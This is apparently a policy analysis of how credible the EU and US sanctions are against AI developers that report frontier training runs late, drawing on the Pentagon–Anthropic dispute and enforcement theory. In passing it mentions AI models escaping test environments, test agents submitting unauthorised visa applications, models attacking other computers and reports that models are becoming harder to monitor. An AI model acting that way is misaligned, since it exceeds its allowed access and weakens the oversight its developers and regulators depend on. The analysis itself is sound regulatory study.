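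Hegseth had relied on two laws, which led to two court cases. The law before Judge Rita Lin in California defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an adversary might sabotage or subvert military systems. She found that Anthropic didn't fit this definition, that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, and that the government should have given the company a chance to respond first. She also found no legal authority for the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

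The Washington appeals court applied a broader procurement law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) summarises the 2–1 decision. The majority held that the law covers the risk that anyone, whatever their motive, might manipulate a product so that it fails to work as needed. It found that Anthropic's restrictions were enough to create that risk. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive acts and didn't cover a supplier that openly enforced its terms.

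This ruling lets the department exclude Claude from its own work and from work its contractors do for it, but doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

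Anthropic stood to lose far more than the $200 million agreement. It told the California court that the full measures would cost it 50–100% of its revenue from defence-related clients and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports the company's claim that it has already lost billions of dollars in business. All these figures come from Anthropic, which had an interest in making them large. Still, most of the pressure seems to have come from the effect on other customers. Judge Lin struck down the ban on contractors' unrelated business, which targeted those customers most directly. No one disputed the department's right to choose its own supplier.

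Anthropic's refusal is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a disclosure deadline, because the company believed that dropping the two restrictions would contradict its founding purpose. Few companies would feel that way about disclosing a compute estimate to two significant figures.

A deadline gives a company no reason to comply if it expects punishment either way. Trump announced the sanctions on Anthropic at 3:47 p.m., 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline, according to the times in the court record. The government later told the court that it worried about hidden changes to Claude regardless of what the contract said. Judge Lin concluded that Anthropic couldn't have escaped the sanctions simply by accepting the terms on 27 February.

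The California ruling also shows how a developer could challenge a penalty for late reporting as retaliation. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's politics and public statements when they announced the sanctions, and the judge used their words as evidence of retaliation. A regulator penalising a developer that had criticised its reporting rules would need to show that it would have imposed the same penalty on one that had not. A fixed deadline makes this easier to show, because anyone can check whether the developer missed it.

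A government would struggle to label a developer a supply-chain risk over a missing report. The Washington court relied on restrictions that Anthropic had built into Claude and on a contract term that the company had rejected, whereas failing to report a training run doesn't change how a product works. Under the court's broad reading, officials could still argue that they can't rule out manipulation of a model whose training they know nothing about.

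### Executives, investors and publicity

Punishing a manager rather than restricting a model lets customers keep the service they depend on. But the AI Act's fines for general-purpose models fall on the provider, so an executive personally risks little by missing the two-week deadline. In the United States, refusing a formal demand under the Defense Production Act can lead to prison, and knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a federal crime. A developer commits neither offence by staying silent when no federal rule requires it to disclose.

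Criminal cases also take years and require proof of what a particular person knew. If the board leaves the compute estimate to an engineer and the notice to a lawyer, each can blame the other. Requiring one named executive to sign the notice would remove much of the doubt about who knew what, though it might make that person slow to sign anything uncertain.

Securities law became more relevant to AI developers when Anthropic listed on Nasdaq in November 2026. American listed companies must publish regular reports and announce certain important events, usually within four business days. Starting a training run isn't one of those events. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that silence alone can't support a claim under the main anti-fraud rule, which covers false statements and half-truths. The rules for a company's first share offering are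 stricter, because investors can also sue if the registration document omits a material fact that the law requires.

Suppose a listed developer tells investors that it complies with the AI Act while its notice for the example run is two months overdue. Shareholders could argue that the statement was misleading. They would have to show that the missing notice mattered to a reasonable investor, which is easier if it exposed the company to a $1.2 billion fine or a blocked launch. For a company as large as Alphabet, Google's owner, one overdue notice might be too small to matter. Securities law therefore adds most when the other sanctions are already serious, and it doesn't apply in the same way to private companies that stay silent. Any information that securities law brings out also goes to the public, often after the run has ended.

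Investors don't necessarily punish a developer for delaying a training run. In late 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was postponing the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. Anthropic's shares were trading about 8% higher that day, at around $99, The National reports. One day's price proves very little, especially since the company had listed less than two weeks earlier and AI shares were volatile. But the announcement shows that a listed developer can reveal something about its training schedule before a run without obvious harm.

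Publicity is the easiest sanction to impose. A regulator can announce in an afternoon that a developer's notice is overdue, provided it respects confidentiality rules. The European Commission already criticises developers in public. etailment reports that, after the escapes from test environments, the Commission's spokesman said it was high time providers got their advanced models under control. In Australia, OpenAI apologised following public anger, but only after keeping quiet for weeks.

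Publicly naming late developers works only after somebody notices that a report is missing, and its effect depends on the audience. A bank may hesitate to buy from a company that ignores regulators, but most people who use a chatbot won't switch because of a late compute estimate. If several developers are late, being named may not embarrass any of them.

### Developers abroad

The EU can put pressure on a developer in California or China mainly by restricting access to its market. The AI Act requires foreign companies that place models on that market to appoint a representative in the EU. A company that earns billions from European customers has a good reason to comply even if all its chips are in Texas, but one that sells nothing in Europe can ignore a market ban.

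The Act may well apply to a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download, even if it earns nothing from European users. The Commission couldn't recall the downloaded copies, but it could ask large websites to stop hosting the weights and warn European companies not to use them. The laboratory would then lose some influence but little money.

Chip controls affect even developers that have no interest in European customers. Belfield notes that the goods covered by the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which restricts trade in nuclear technology, each have between six and 59 manufacturers, more than many steps in the AI chip supply chain. He proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries could import the best chips only if an international agency certified their oversight of AI training. A government that tolerated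 unreported runs would then put all its companies' imports of those chips at risk.

The threat of an export ban weakens after chips are delivered, because a ban doesn't switch off the chips a developer already has in its own country. Smuggling and domestically made chips weaken it further, and a developer may be able to rent computing power in another country over the internet. Amodei has called on Congress to block China's remote access to data centres and tighten controls on chips and the machines that make them, according to The National.

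A government also can't threaten to cut off chips that it already refuses to sell. Export controls on China are meant to slow its AI development. Washington would have to offer some access before it could make that access conditional on disclosure, and offering it would work against the controls' purpose. The tighter the controls, the less Chinese developers can gain by reporting a run to anyone abroad.

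The EU has less control over chips than the United States. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed to manufacture the most advanced ones, but the Dutch government, not the AI Office, licenses their export. Even a complete export ban would take years to affect how many chips a developer could buy, so it is not a plausible penalty for an American company that files a disclosure three weeks late.

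### Harm to the government's own side

The Pentagon dispute shows that a government may badly need the company it is punishing. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the meeting where he set the deadline. The department then gave itself 180 days to remove the model, which it was using in military operations. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received its formal notice, a senior official emailed the company to say that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. By April officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on Mythos, its new model for finding software weaknesses. Trade associations told the US District Court for the Northern District of California that the sanctions had ended contracts and disrupted their members' work.

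The department went ahead anyway, so a developer can't assume that a government will always avoid sanctions that hurt itself. But Hegseth thought that control over military operations was at stake. If a notice were two weeks late, the European Commission would have much less reason to disable a model that hospitals, banks and perhaps its own staff rely on. Users would blame the Commission, and the developer could end the dispute at any time by sending the one-page notice.

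A threat to make a model unavailable becomes harder to carry out as more people depend on the model. The largest developers are the most likely to train above the threshold, and they also tend to have the most users. The government therefore has more revenue to threaten, but also more reasons not to follow through. The developer of the example run can miss its deadline and still be fairly confident that its existing models will be available the next day.

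## What makes the threat of a sanction credible

A developer that misses a deadline and expects no serious consequences is predicting how the government will act. Its lawyers know that the European Commission can fine it 3% of turnover or ask it to withdraw a model, but they may doubt that officials would do either over a one-page notice. In the break-even calculation, that doubt lowers p, the chance of paying, however large the fine is.

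In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling describes a threat as an announcement that someone will do something he would rather not do if the time came. The other side can see this reluctance and may ignore the threat. A threat therefore works only if the person making it would carry it out or has given up the choice not to.

Schelling gives the example of a house sale. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 wants the seller to believe that he will pay at most $16,000. Saying so achieves little, since he would obviously pay $17,000 rather than lose the house. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third person, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Buying at $17,000 would then cost him $22,000 in total, so the seller has to believe him.

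A legislature can do something similar by making the penalty for a missed deadline automatic. Under the AI Act, the Commission "may" impose a fine but doesn't have to. To fine a developer for a late notice, officials would have to spend months on the case and defend it in court. They would also sour relations with a company whose help they need, and the notice may have arrived by then. One late notice is hardly worth that trouble by itself. The main reason to pursue it is to show other developers that the deadline is enforced.

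### Small sanctions with larger ones behind them

Ian Ayres, a legal scholar, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, argue in *Responsive Regulation* (1992) that a regulator has trouble making credible threats if its only sanction is drastic. Companies know that a regulator that can only close them down can't respond to minor offences. Ayres and Braithwaite recommend a pyramid of responses. The regulator mostly uses persuasion, which is at the base. Above it are warning letters, civil penalties, criminal penalties and finally the suspension or loss of a licence. The regulator moves up when a company won't cooperate and back down when it does.

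The hypothetical developer with $40 billion in revenue gains $50 million by reporting 90 days late. Suppose the Commission's only sanction were a one-year ban on its main model, which would cost it $4 billion in European sales. If the developer thinks there is a 1% chance of a ban over a late notice, the expected cost is $40 million, and it will report late. A fine of $120 million with a 50% chance of payment has an expected cost of $60 million, so it deters the delay even though it is much smaller than the loss from a ban.

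Fining a developer first also makes a ban easier to impose. A developer that has paid a fine and still hasn't sent the notice is openly defying the Commission, so a ban would look far less excessive. If the chance of a ban then rises to 10%, staying silent has an expected cost of $400 million. The percentages are assumptions, but the increase in the chance of a ban is the core of Ayres and Braithwaite's argument.

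A small first fine can persuade a developer that expects a much larger one next time. In the Haifa day-care experiment, a small fine made parents arrive later, but the centres never raised it above 10 shekels for parents who kept coming late. The Pentagon made the opposite mistake in its dispute with Anthropic. Hegseth went from a demand to a ban on business with military contractors in three days, without first trying a smaller penalty that might have produced a settlement.

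### How a record of enforcement changes expectations

Schelling also noticed that someone who splits a threat into a series of smaller ones can prove on the first few that he will carry out the rest. Whenever a regulator deals with a late report, it shows developers, intentionally or not, whether it will carry out its later threats.

Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that the Commission is strict, and fines 60% of the late notices it discovers, or lenient, and fines 5%. It then watches what happens to its rivals and revises its opinion by the ordinary rules of probability:

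| What the developer has seen | Chance that the Commission is strict | Chance of a fine for its own late notice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 33% |
| One late notice, no fine | 30% | 21% |
| Two late notices, no fine | 15% | 13% |
| Three late notices, no fine | 7% | 9% |
| One late notice, fined | 92% | 56% |

If the fine is $120 million and the developer gains $50 million by not reporting on time, it will report on time only if it thinks the chance of having to pay the fine is at least 42%. Its estimate starts lower but reaches that level after one rival has paid, and the Commission may then never have to fine anyone else. Three cases of leniency lower the estimate to 9%, and the fine would have to be much larger to make up for them.

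But the developer has to know about the late notices. If the public learns only of fines, a year without fines could mean that the Commission is lenient or that every notice arrived on time. The European record so far is ambiguous in this way.

### The AI Office's first requests

The Commission's powers over developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026, and the detailed procedure for evaluations and fines followed on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page.

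The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in the EU, and Wright's *AI Round-Up* (2026) both give this date. Mondaq's date of 29 August is too late, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the requests had gone out. The later date may come from a LinkedIn post that Virkkunen published that weekend, which Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) quotes.

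Reports also differ on how many companies received questions. Mondaq reports that more than 30 were asked about copyright and training data, and that the most advanced developers received separate questions about security. In October, Virkkunen said about ten companies were asked about security and about 20 about copyright and data, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. More than 30 is therefore probably the total for both topics. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, also used it as the total, referring to more than 30 companies "in two main areas", as TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA* reports.

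In its security requests, the Commission asked developers how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model. It also asked what access outside evaluators get, what developers do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model after release, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. Wright reports that the Commission also asked about tests for hacking ability, safeguards against unauthorised actions, and procedures for when a model escapes its test environment. The Commission enclosed guidance on how an outside evaluation should work.

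Only the copyright requests are publicly linked to training, and they were for summaries of training data and explanations of how companies comply with copyright law. No published account mentions a question about how much compute a run used, when it began or whether another was planned. If no such question was asked, a developer that had never sent a notice for the example run could have answered everything truthfully without revealing the run.

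*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request the documentation that developers must keep, and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. For a finished model, that documentation must include the compute and time spent on training. A regulator that wants to know about runs in progress could add two questions about them to its next request.

### Binding requests with a friendly title

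Mätzler says the letters were titled "Simple request for information". Regnier also called them simple requests when he declined to name the recipients, and said that the dialogue with all the companies was continuing. The word "simple" could mislead a developer, because under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, a company is free not to answer a simple request.

The Commission's requests to model developers are binding. Under Article 91, the developer "shall supply" what the Commission asks for. A developer that ignores a request or answers it wrongly risks a fine under Article 101. The deadlines set in August don't appear to be public.

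For a few weeks, the companies that received the questions were not publicly identified. In October Virkkunen confirmed that they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). By the second week of November, the companies asked about security had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers, ECO reports. Virkkunen didn't say whether the answers were complete, or whether the companies asked about copyright had also replied.

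On 6 November, the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their incidents. According to Uuk, it also asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

| Date in 2026 | Step | Days since the powers began |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August | The Commission's powers begin | 0 |
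| 10 August | Procedure for evaluations and fines enters into force | 8 |
| 24 August | The AI Office sends its first requests | 22 |
| 9 October | Press reports carry Virkkunen's confirmation of some recipients | 68 |
| 6 November | The AI Office sends OpenAI and Anthropic further questions | 96 |
| Early December | No formal proceeding or fine publicly known | About 120 |

The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that such requests are a preliminary step before a possible formal investigation. In November, Virkkunen still said only that the Commission could open investigations.

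The Commission first used its power three weeks after receiving it, which is quick for a public body, and companies evidently took its letters seriously enough to answer them. But 74 days passed between the first questions and the follow-up, long enough to complete two of the example runs one after the other. The Commission has shown that it will ask questions, but developers still have no case from which to estimate what happens to a company that doesn't answer or that sends a notice late.

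### Staff, politicians and industry

A regulator also needs staff who can understand developers' answers. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, described the unit that oversees the most capable models as small and cited a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The Digital Omnibus has meanwhile added to the AI Office's work by making it supervise many of the products that developers build on their own models.

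Since then the Office has appointed an Oxford computer scientist, Alessandro Abate, as its lead scientific adviser. It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*. Forkast (2026) reports that the Office was recruiting about 40 contract staff, including technologists and lawyers, with applications due by 8 September. Even so, Virkkunen says the models are now so advanced that evaluating them takes great expertise and enough time.

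Chasing a missing notice takes little staff time, since one official could write to all the leading developers every month. A staff shortage matters more later, when a company disputes its compute figure or appeals against a fine. A small office that has to choose its cases will probably prioritize one about a model that attacks other companies' computers over one about a late form, and developers can predict that.

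Political backing follows the same priorities. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company's blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. The open letter to the European Council in November called for the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. Virkkunen has promised "all necessary steps". This support followed attacks on real computers, and it would not necessarily protect an official who fined a popular company over a compute estimate.

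Governments also hesitate to slow their own industry. This concern constrains the EU less than the United States, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. But Virkkunen wants Europe to build its own models faster so that it doesn't depend on foreign ones, and until it has them, withdrawing a foreign model would hurt European users. A fine avoids that problem, so the threat of a fine is more credible than the threat of a ban.

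Borak (2026) reports in *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI* that Google DeepMind and Anthropic have argued for industry-led safety standards developed alongside government oversight. They say this could prevent a race to the bottom. It could also leave the AI Office reluctant to antagonise companies whose engineers it needs to write the standards.

### The case for cooperation first

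The AI Office has said that it prefers discussion to formal enforcement. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission calls technical discussions about compliance its "first tool of choice". It planned to intensify them after August 2026 and to use its formal powers where discussions weren't enough.

There are good reasons for this approach. A developer in regular contact with officials may mention an unusual training run that no questionnaire would have covered. The rules are also new, and the Commission's guidelines allow honest disagreement about when the two weeks begin. If officials fined the first company that misread them, other companies would have their lawyers rewrite every answer, and the AI Office would learn less.

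Companies can also benefit from cooperating. According to Mondaq, the copyright requests went to companies that had neither published a summary of their training data nor taken part in informal discussions, so talking to officials was one way to avoid a formal demand. The Commission has also said that it will trust companies more if they sign the Code of Practice, and that others can expect more requests. This approach is close to what Ayres and Braithwaite recommend for the base of the pyramid.

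Christoph sees an encouraging precedent in the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. The platforms' main duties under the Act began in August 2023. The Commission opened formal proceedings against X within months, and against TikTok, Meta and others later. None of these early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph says platforms took the law more seriously once they saw the Commission requesting information and publishing preliminary findings. He gives no measurements, so this is an informed observer's judgement. The comparison also makes the AI Office's threat look a little more credible than it is, because the platform cases had reached formal proceedings.

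### The case that it teaches companies to wait

The same history looks different to a developer deciding whether to meet a deadline. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found that in March 2026 several leading developers still hadn't published the training-data summaries that the Act requires. The Commission had no power to act until August, and it then sent letters, which gave companies that had ignored the duty for a year another chance to explain themselves.

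Patience is especially harmful when the information loses its value quickly. Suppose the AI Office discovers the missing notice on the day the example run begins. After two weeks of discussions, it sends a formal request with a three-week deadline. The answer is due on day 35, as the run ends. By then the developer has paid no fine and has finished its model before officials could ask for any changes.

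Christoph warns that if early discussions produce only vague assurances, developers "will draw the obvious conclusion" about how willing the AI Office is to confront them. Even when acting in good faith, a compliance manager with ten urgent tasks will put off the one for which other companies got only a friendly phone call.

Cooperation works best for duties that call for judgement. Competent engineers can disagree about how much protection model weights need, and a fine won't settle the question. But whether a notice has reached the AI Office is a matter of fact. Officials can discuss for months how to count synthetic data and still require a provisional estimate on time. The Act also doesn't require them to talk first. Under Article 91, the AI Office "may" begin a structured dialogue before it sends a request.

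### The American demand of October 2026

Within the past year, the US government has forced one company's best models offline and tried to cut the same company off from military contractors. Developers therefore have good reason to believe that it will use severe sanctions, but it hasn't told them what will happen if they report something late.

Its latest demand followed a small incident. MeriTalk (2026) reports that AI agents Anthropic was testing submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website between May and August 2026. One was submitted in May and the other 19 in August, according to UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*. Anthropic informed the department, which had not processed any of the applications. The department's systems were not compromised.

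President Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October to recommend how to oversee AI. In mid-October its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", inadequate corrective action or a failure to take responsibility (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). They called reporting a matter of national security, not a voluntary step. UA.News notes that the published account does not specify how the government will monitor compliance or what sanctions it might impose.

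This threat lacks much of what Schelling's conditions require. A company can't tell how many days count as delay or what sanction it would face. The demand also covers only incidents, so a developer that completed the example run without one would have nothing to report.

After the events of 2026, no American developer would entirely dismiss this threat, even though it is vague. But it won't make companies disclose on time if they can expect punishment either way, as in the Pentagon dispute. They may then decide that their relations with the White House matter more than meeting the deadline.

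Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the task force. On 17 October he said Americans want to know "the government is the cop on the beat" and that companies are responsible if their products hack websites. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider mandatory reporting. He also said the government should be informed at each step while "not holding people back" from developing the technology. These two aims are compatible if officials only want to receive reports, but they conflict when a report reveals something serious enough to justify stopping a run.

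The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if the days are counted from its creation. Stan counts from 15 October, when the task force adopted its charter, which gives 12 February. The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, is to build a system for companies to give early warning of breaches, hacks and similar problems.

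Any binding duty would have to come later. The president could ask Congress for a law or use the Defense Production Act, as President Biden's administration did. The accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September can't impose such a duty because it is voluntary, although Trump calls it "morally binding".

American officials have obtained some disclosure without legally requiring it. An executive order of 2 June set up a process for developers to submit models voluntarily for government review up to 30 days before release. Wright reports that the government reviewed individual customers for GPT-5.6 before OpenAI released the model in July. After Fable 5 was suspended in June, a company might not have felt entirely free to refuse. The review happens after training, so it gives officials influence over the release but not over the training run.

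### After the November elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly because of concern about AI and data centres, according to voter surveys in a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises. The new Congress takes office on 3 January 2027, about four weeks before the task force's recommendations are due.

The most immediate change is to congressional investigations. The majority controls the committees, which can issue subpoenas and question executives in public. A developer that keeps a large run from the government will therefore have more reason to fear being asked about it under oath. But committees can't fine developers for late reports, and they usually become interested in a company after something has gone wrong.

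Legislation is a slower route. Pending bills, including the one from Senators Schatz and Warner that sets daily penalties, lapse when the old Congress ends, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump can veto any bill that passes, and overriding him takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers. A reporting law has its best chance if the task force recommends mandatory reports, since the president would then be signing his own officials' proposal.

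The elections may also make the European threat somewhat more credible. Fining an American developer could provoke Washington, and EU leaders now hope that a weakened Trump and a more sympathetic Congress will be more willing to agree on international rules. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called working with Congress an opportunity but said it would take time. Trump still conducts foreign and trade policy until January 2029, so the AI Office can't count on Congress to protect it from his reaction to the first large fine.

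## How developers delay disclosure

Even when a developer expects a fine for missing a deadline, it can often get more time legally by disputing how to count its compute, asking officials to explain their questions, claiming that the answers are secret or taking the regulator to court. Companies with nothing to hide do all of these things too, so officials have to work out whether a developer is stalling or has a real difficulty. They have 35 days to do this for the example run.

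There is no publicly known dispute of this kind over a training run report. The closest cases involve other information that technology companies had to hand over, mainly training data summaries and, in competition inquiries, internal documents.

| Form of delay | Lawful in the EU? | What existing EU law does about it |
|---|---|---|
| Disputing whether the run counts | Yes, but the developer is in breach if it sends no notice and turns out to be wrong | The two weeks keep running |
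| Keeping below the threshold | Yes | The Commission can designate a smaller model for its capabilities |
| Saying nothing | No, once the duty applies | Fine of up to 3% of turnover |
| Answering in part | No, if the answer is incomplete or misleading | The same fine |
| Answering in bulk | Usually | Nothing specific |
| Asking for clarification or more time | Yes | Officials may refuse |
| Claiming trade secrets | Yes, to keep information from the public; rarely, to keep it from the regulator | Officials must protect the secrets |
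| Suing and seeking a stay | Yes | The duty continues unless a court suspends it |
| Keeping a model in-house or out of Europe | Often | Some internal use counts as placing the model on the market |
| Waiting for a weaker rule | Only if the developer complies in the meantime | The old rule applies until lawmakers change it |

### Arguing over what counts

Suppose a developer has a model with 200 billion parameters write 10 trillion tokens of practice problems, keeps the best tenth, and then uses 7 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the problems took 4 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines count the rejected problems too, which brings the total to 1.1 × 10^25, so the developer must give notice. If it counted only the problems it kept, the total would be 7.4 × 10^24 and it would not have to.

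The guidelines are clear in that case but ambiguous in others. Compute used to generate synthetic data doesn't count if the data is publicly accessible, so the developer might post its practice problems on an obscure web page and leave out all 4 × 10^24 FLOP. Failed experiments don't count either. If training becomes unstable and the engineers return to a copy saved a week earlier, the developer can argue that the discarded week was a failed experiment because it contributed nothing to the final weights. In distillation, the developer may leave out the compute that trained the parent model but must count the compute the parent uses to write private training examples. A developer might call the whole process distillation and leave out both.

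A developer could also claim that further training creates a separate model. It might release a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, train it for another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and present the result as a new model that used only 3 × 10^24. This argument is weak because the Commission treats further training by the original developer as part of the same model.

Disputes like these matter only near the threshold. The developer in the example would have to exclude 58% of the run's compute to avoid the duty, and no reasonable reading of the guidelines allows that.

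The best evidence of good faith is when the developer raises its question. It knows how much synthetic data it will use while it is planning the run, so it can ask then and show the total with and without the disputed part. A developer that first raises the problem after the AI Office has written to it looks much less sincere. Officials can also compare the compute it reports with the figure it used to reserve chips, because it has to pay for all its compute, including any it leaves out of the report.

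EU law gives an honest developer little reason to wait for an answer before sending the notice, because the developer can argue at the same time that its model poses no systemic risk. Staying silent is riskier, because the Commission can fine the developer for negligence if it misread the rule. But the guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Commission would struggle to defend a fine on a company that had followed a plausible reading of an unclear rule.

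### Staying under the threshold

A developer can lawfully plan a run of 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to avoid the European duty, much as a business can keep its sales just below the level at which it must register for tax. This delays disclosure until the model is released or somebody tells the Commission how capable it is.

The 30% margin for estimates makes a smaller gain possible. On the example run's chips, an estimated 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP would take just under 14 days. If the run continues to 1.1 × 10^25, it crosses the threshold a day and a half before it ends on day 16. A notice sent two weeks after the crossing would arrive on day 28 or 29, when the model had been finished for 12 days. A single underestimate could be a mistake, but a developer whose estimates are always slightly below the threshold and whose totals are always slightly above it is probably underestimating deliberately.

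Many capable models fall below a compute threshold without their developers trying to avoid it. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and some took far less. *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, adds that these include models at the frontier of AI capability. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms.

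His figure is lower than past growth suggests. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2023, and three years of fourfold annual growth would bring the largest runs to about 1.3 × 10^27. The comparison is rough because his figure covers only "most" models, and a few could be very large. But Anthropic seems to have expected faster growth. According to a quotation on the programmer Willison's blog, the company told the researcher Ethan Mollick in early 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet wasn't a 10^26 FLOP model, though future models would be "much bigger".

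California's SB 53 requires a transparency report only for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, so most of the Claude models of 2026 apparently didn't need one. The European threshold is 10^25 FLOP and may cover many of them. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP would fall below California's threshold, even though it used nearly four times as much compute as the example run.

McCandlish's statement is evidence that the threshold is badly placed, and it would be unfair to call it an admission of evasion. He volunteered figures that developers usually keep secret from competitors. He also said that Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 for large developers since June 2026, and he expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most because he believes it trains more efficiently. However, no outsider has checked the figures, and Anthropic already faces a 10^25 threshold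 in Europe, so a matching American one would add little to its obligations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made a related point about single measurements on the same day. Jakub Pachocki, his counterpart at OpenAI, had proposed that developers agree on a speed limit based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Kaplan replied that reinforcement learning can make a model much more capable without changing this number, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. He compared the loss of several models with their scores on an index of capability that Anthropic uses internally:

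| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan also warned that developers could manipulate the measurement once a limit depended on it, and that a limit on pretraining alone might push them towards more reinforcement learning. The EU's threshold is harder to avoid this way, because compute for reinforcement learning counts towards it. But the threshold doesn't account for improvements in algorithms, which need no extra compute.

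Officials might suspect a developer of deliberately staying under the 10^25 FLOP threshold if it trains several models to just below it, or if its planning documents mention the threshold as a reason to stop. Even if they prove the intention, the developer has broken no rule. Officials can instead designate the model because of its capabilities, but only after they learn what it can do.

### Saying nothing

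Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers to publish a summary of the data used to train each general-purpose model, using a Commission template. Blankvoort and colleagues developed a framework for grading these summaries, drawing on software quality management standards, and applied it to five summaries, mainly from open-source developers. Four passed, and the summary for Apertus, a model from the Swiss AI initiative, received top marks throughout. Microsoft's summary for its Phi model failed.

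They found no summary from OpenAI, Google or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Some companies had published a paragraph or two about data in other documents, which falls far short of the template. Five summaries are too few to judge the quality of the industry's reporting, but small teams of researchers produced good ones, so the work can't have been too difficult for companies with thousands of employees. The large companies may have had more to lose, since a list of data sources can help copyright holders decide whom to sue.

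Blankvoort and colleagues suspect that the companies were exploiting the year without enforcement. Some still had no summary when the Commission sent its letters in August 2026, so they had delayed disclosure by more than a year. The public doesn't know which companies those were.

Some of this nondisclosure may be lawful, because the deadline for models already on the market before August 2025 is August 2027. The Commission treats further training by the same developer as part of the same model, so a company could claim the later deadline for a 2026 product built on a model from early 2025. Officials can test such a claim by asking when the underlying pretraining took place and when the company first sold the resulting model.

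California obtained more from two of the same companies, OpenAI and xAI. Its AB 2013, a separate law from SB 53, has required developers since 1 January 2026 to post a high-level summary of their training data, and both companies have done so, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). AB 2013 sets no penalty of its own, but the state can probably enforce it through its unfair competition law, and its Department of Justice has asked for money to do that. The companies may have complied with California's law because enforcement was possible from the first day, because it requires less detail than the EU does, or both. OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources, such as public material, data from partners and synthetic data.

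### Waiting for a weaker rule

A developer can also hope that lawmakers will abolish or relax a duty before anyone enforces it. President Trump revoked the order requiring the American quarterly reports before the first report was due, so no company had to file one, whether or not it had been hoping for a repeal.

In Europe, the developer of the example run can hope that the Commission's review raises the threshold above 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. It might then argue that the change excuses an earlier missed notice, because EU law gives defendants the benefit of a later, milder criminal rule. That argument would probably fail if the threshold rose only because technology had advanced, and courts might not apply the principle to this kind of fine.

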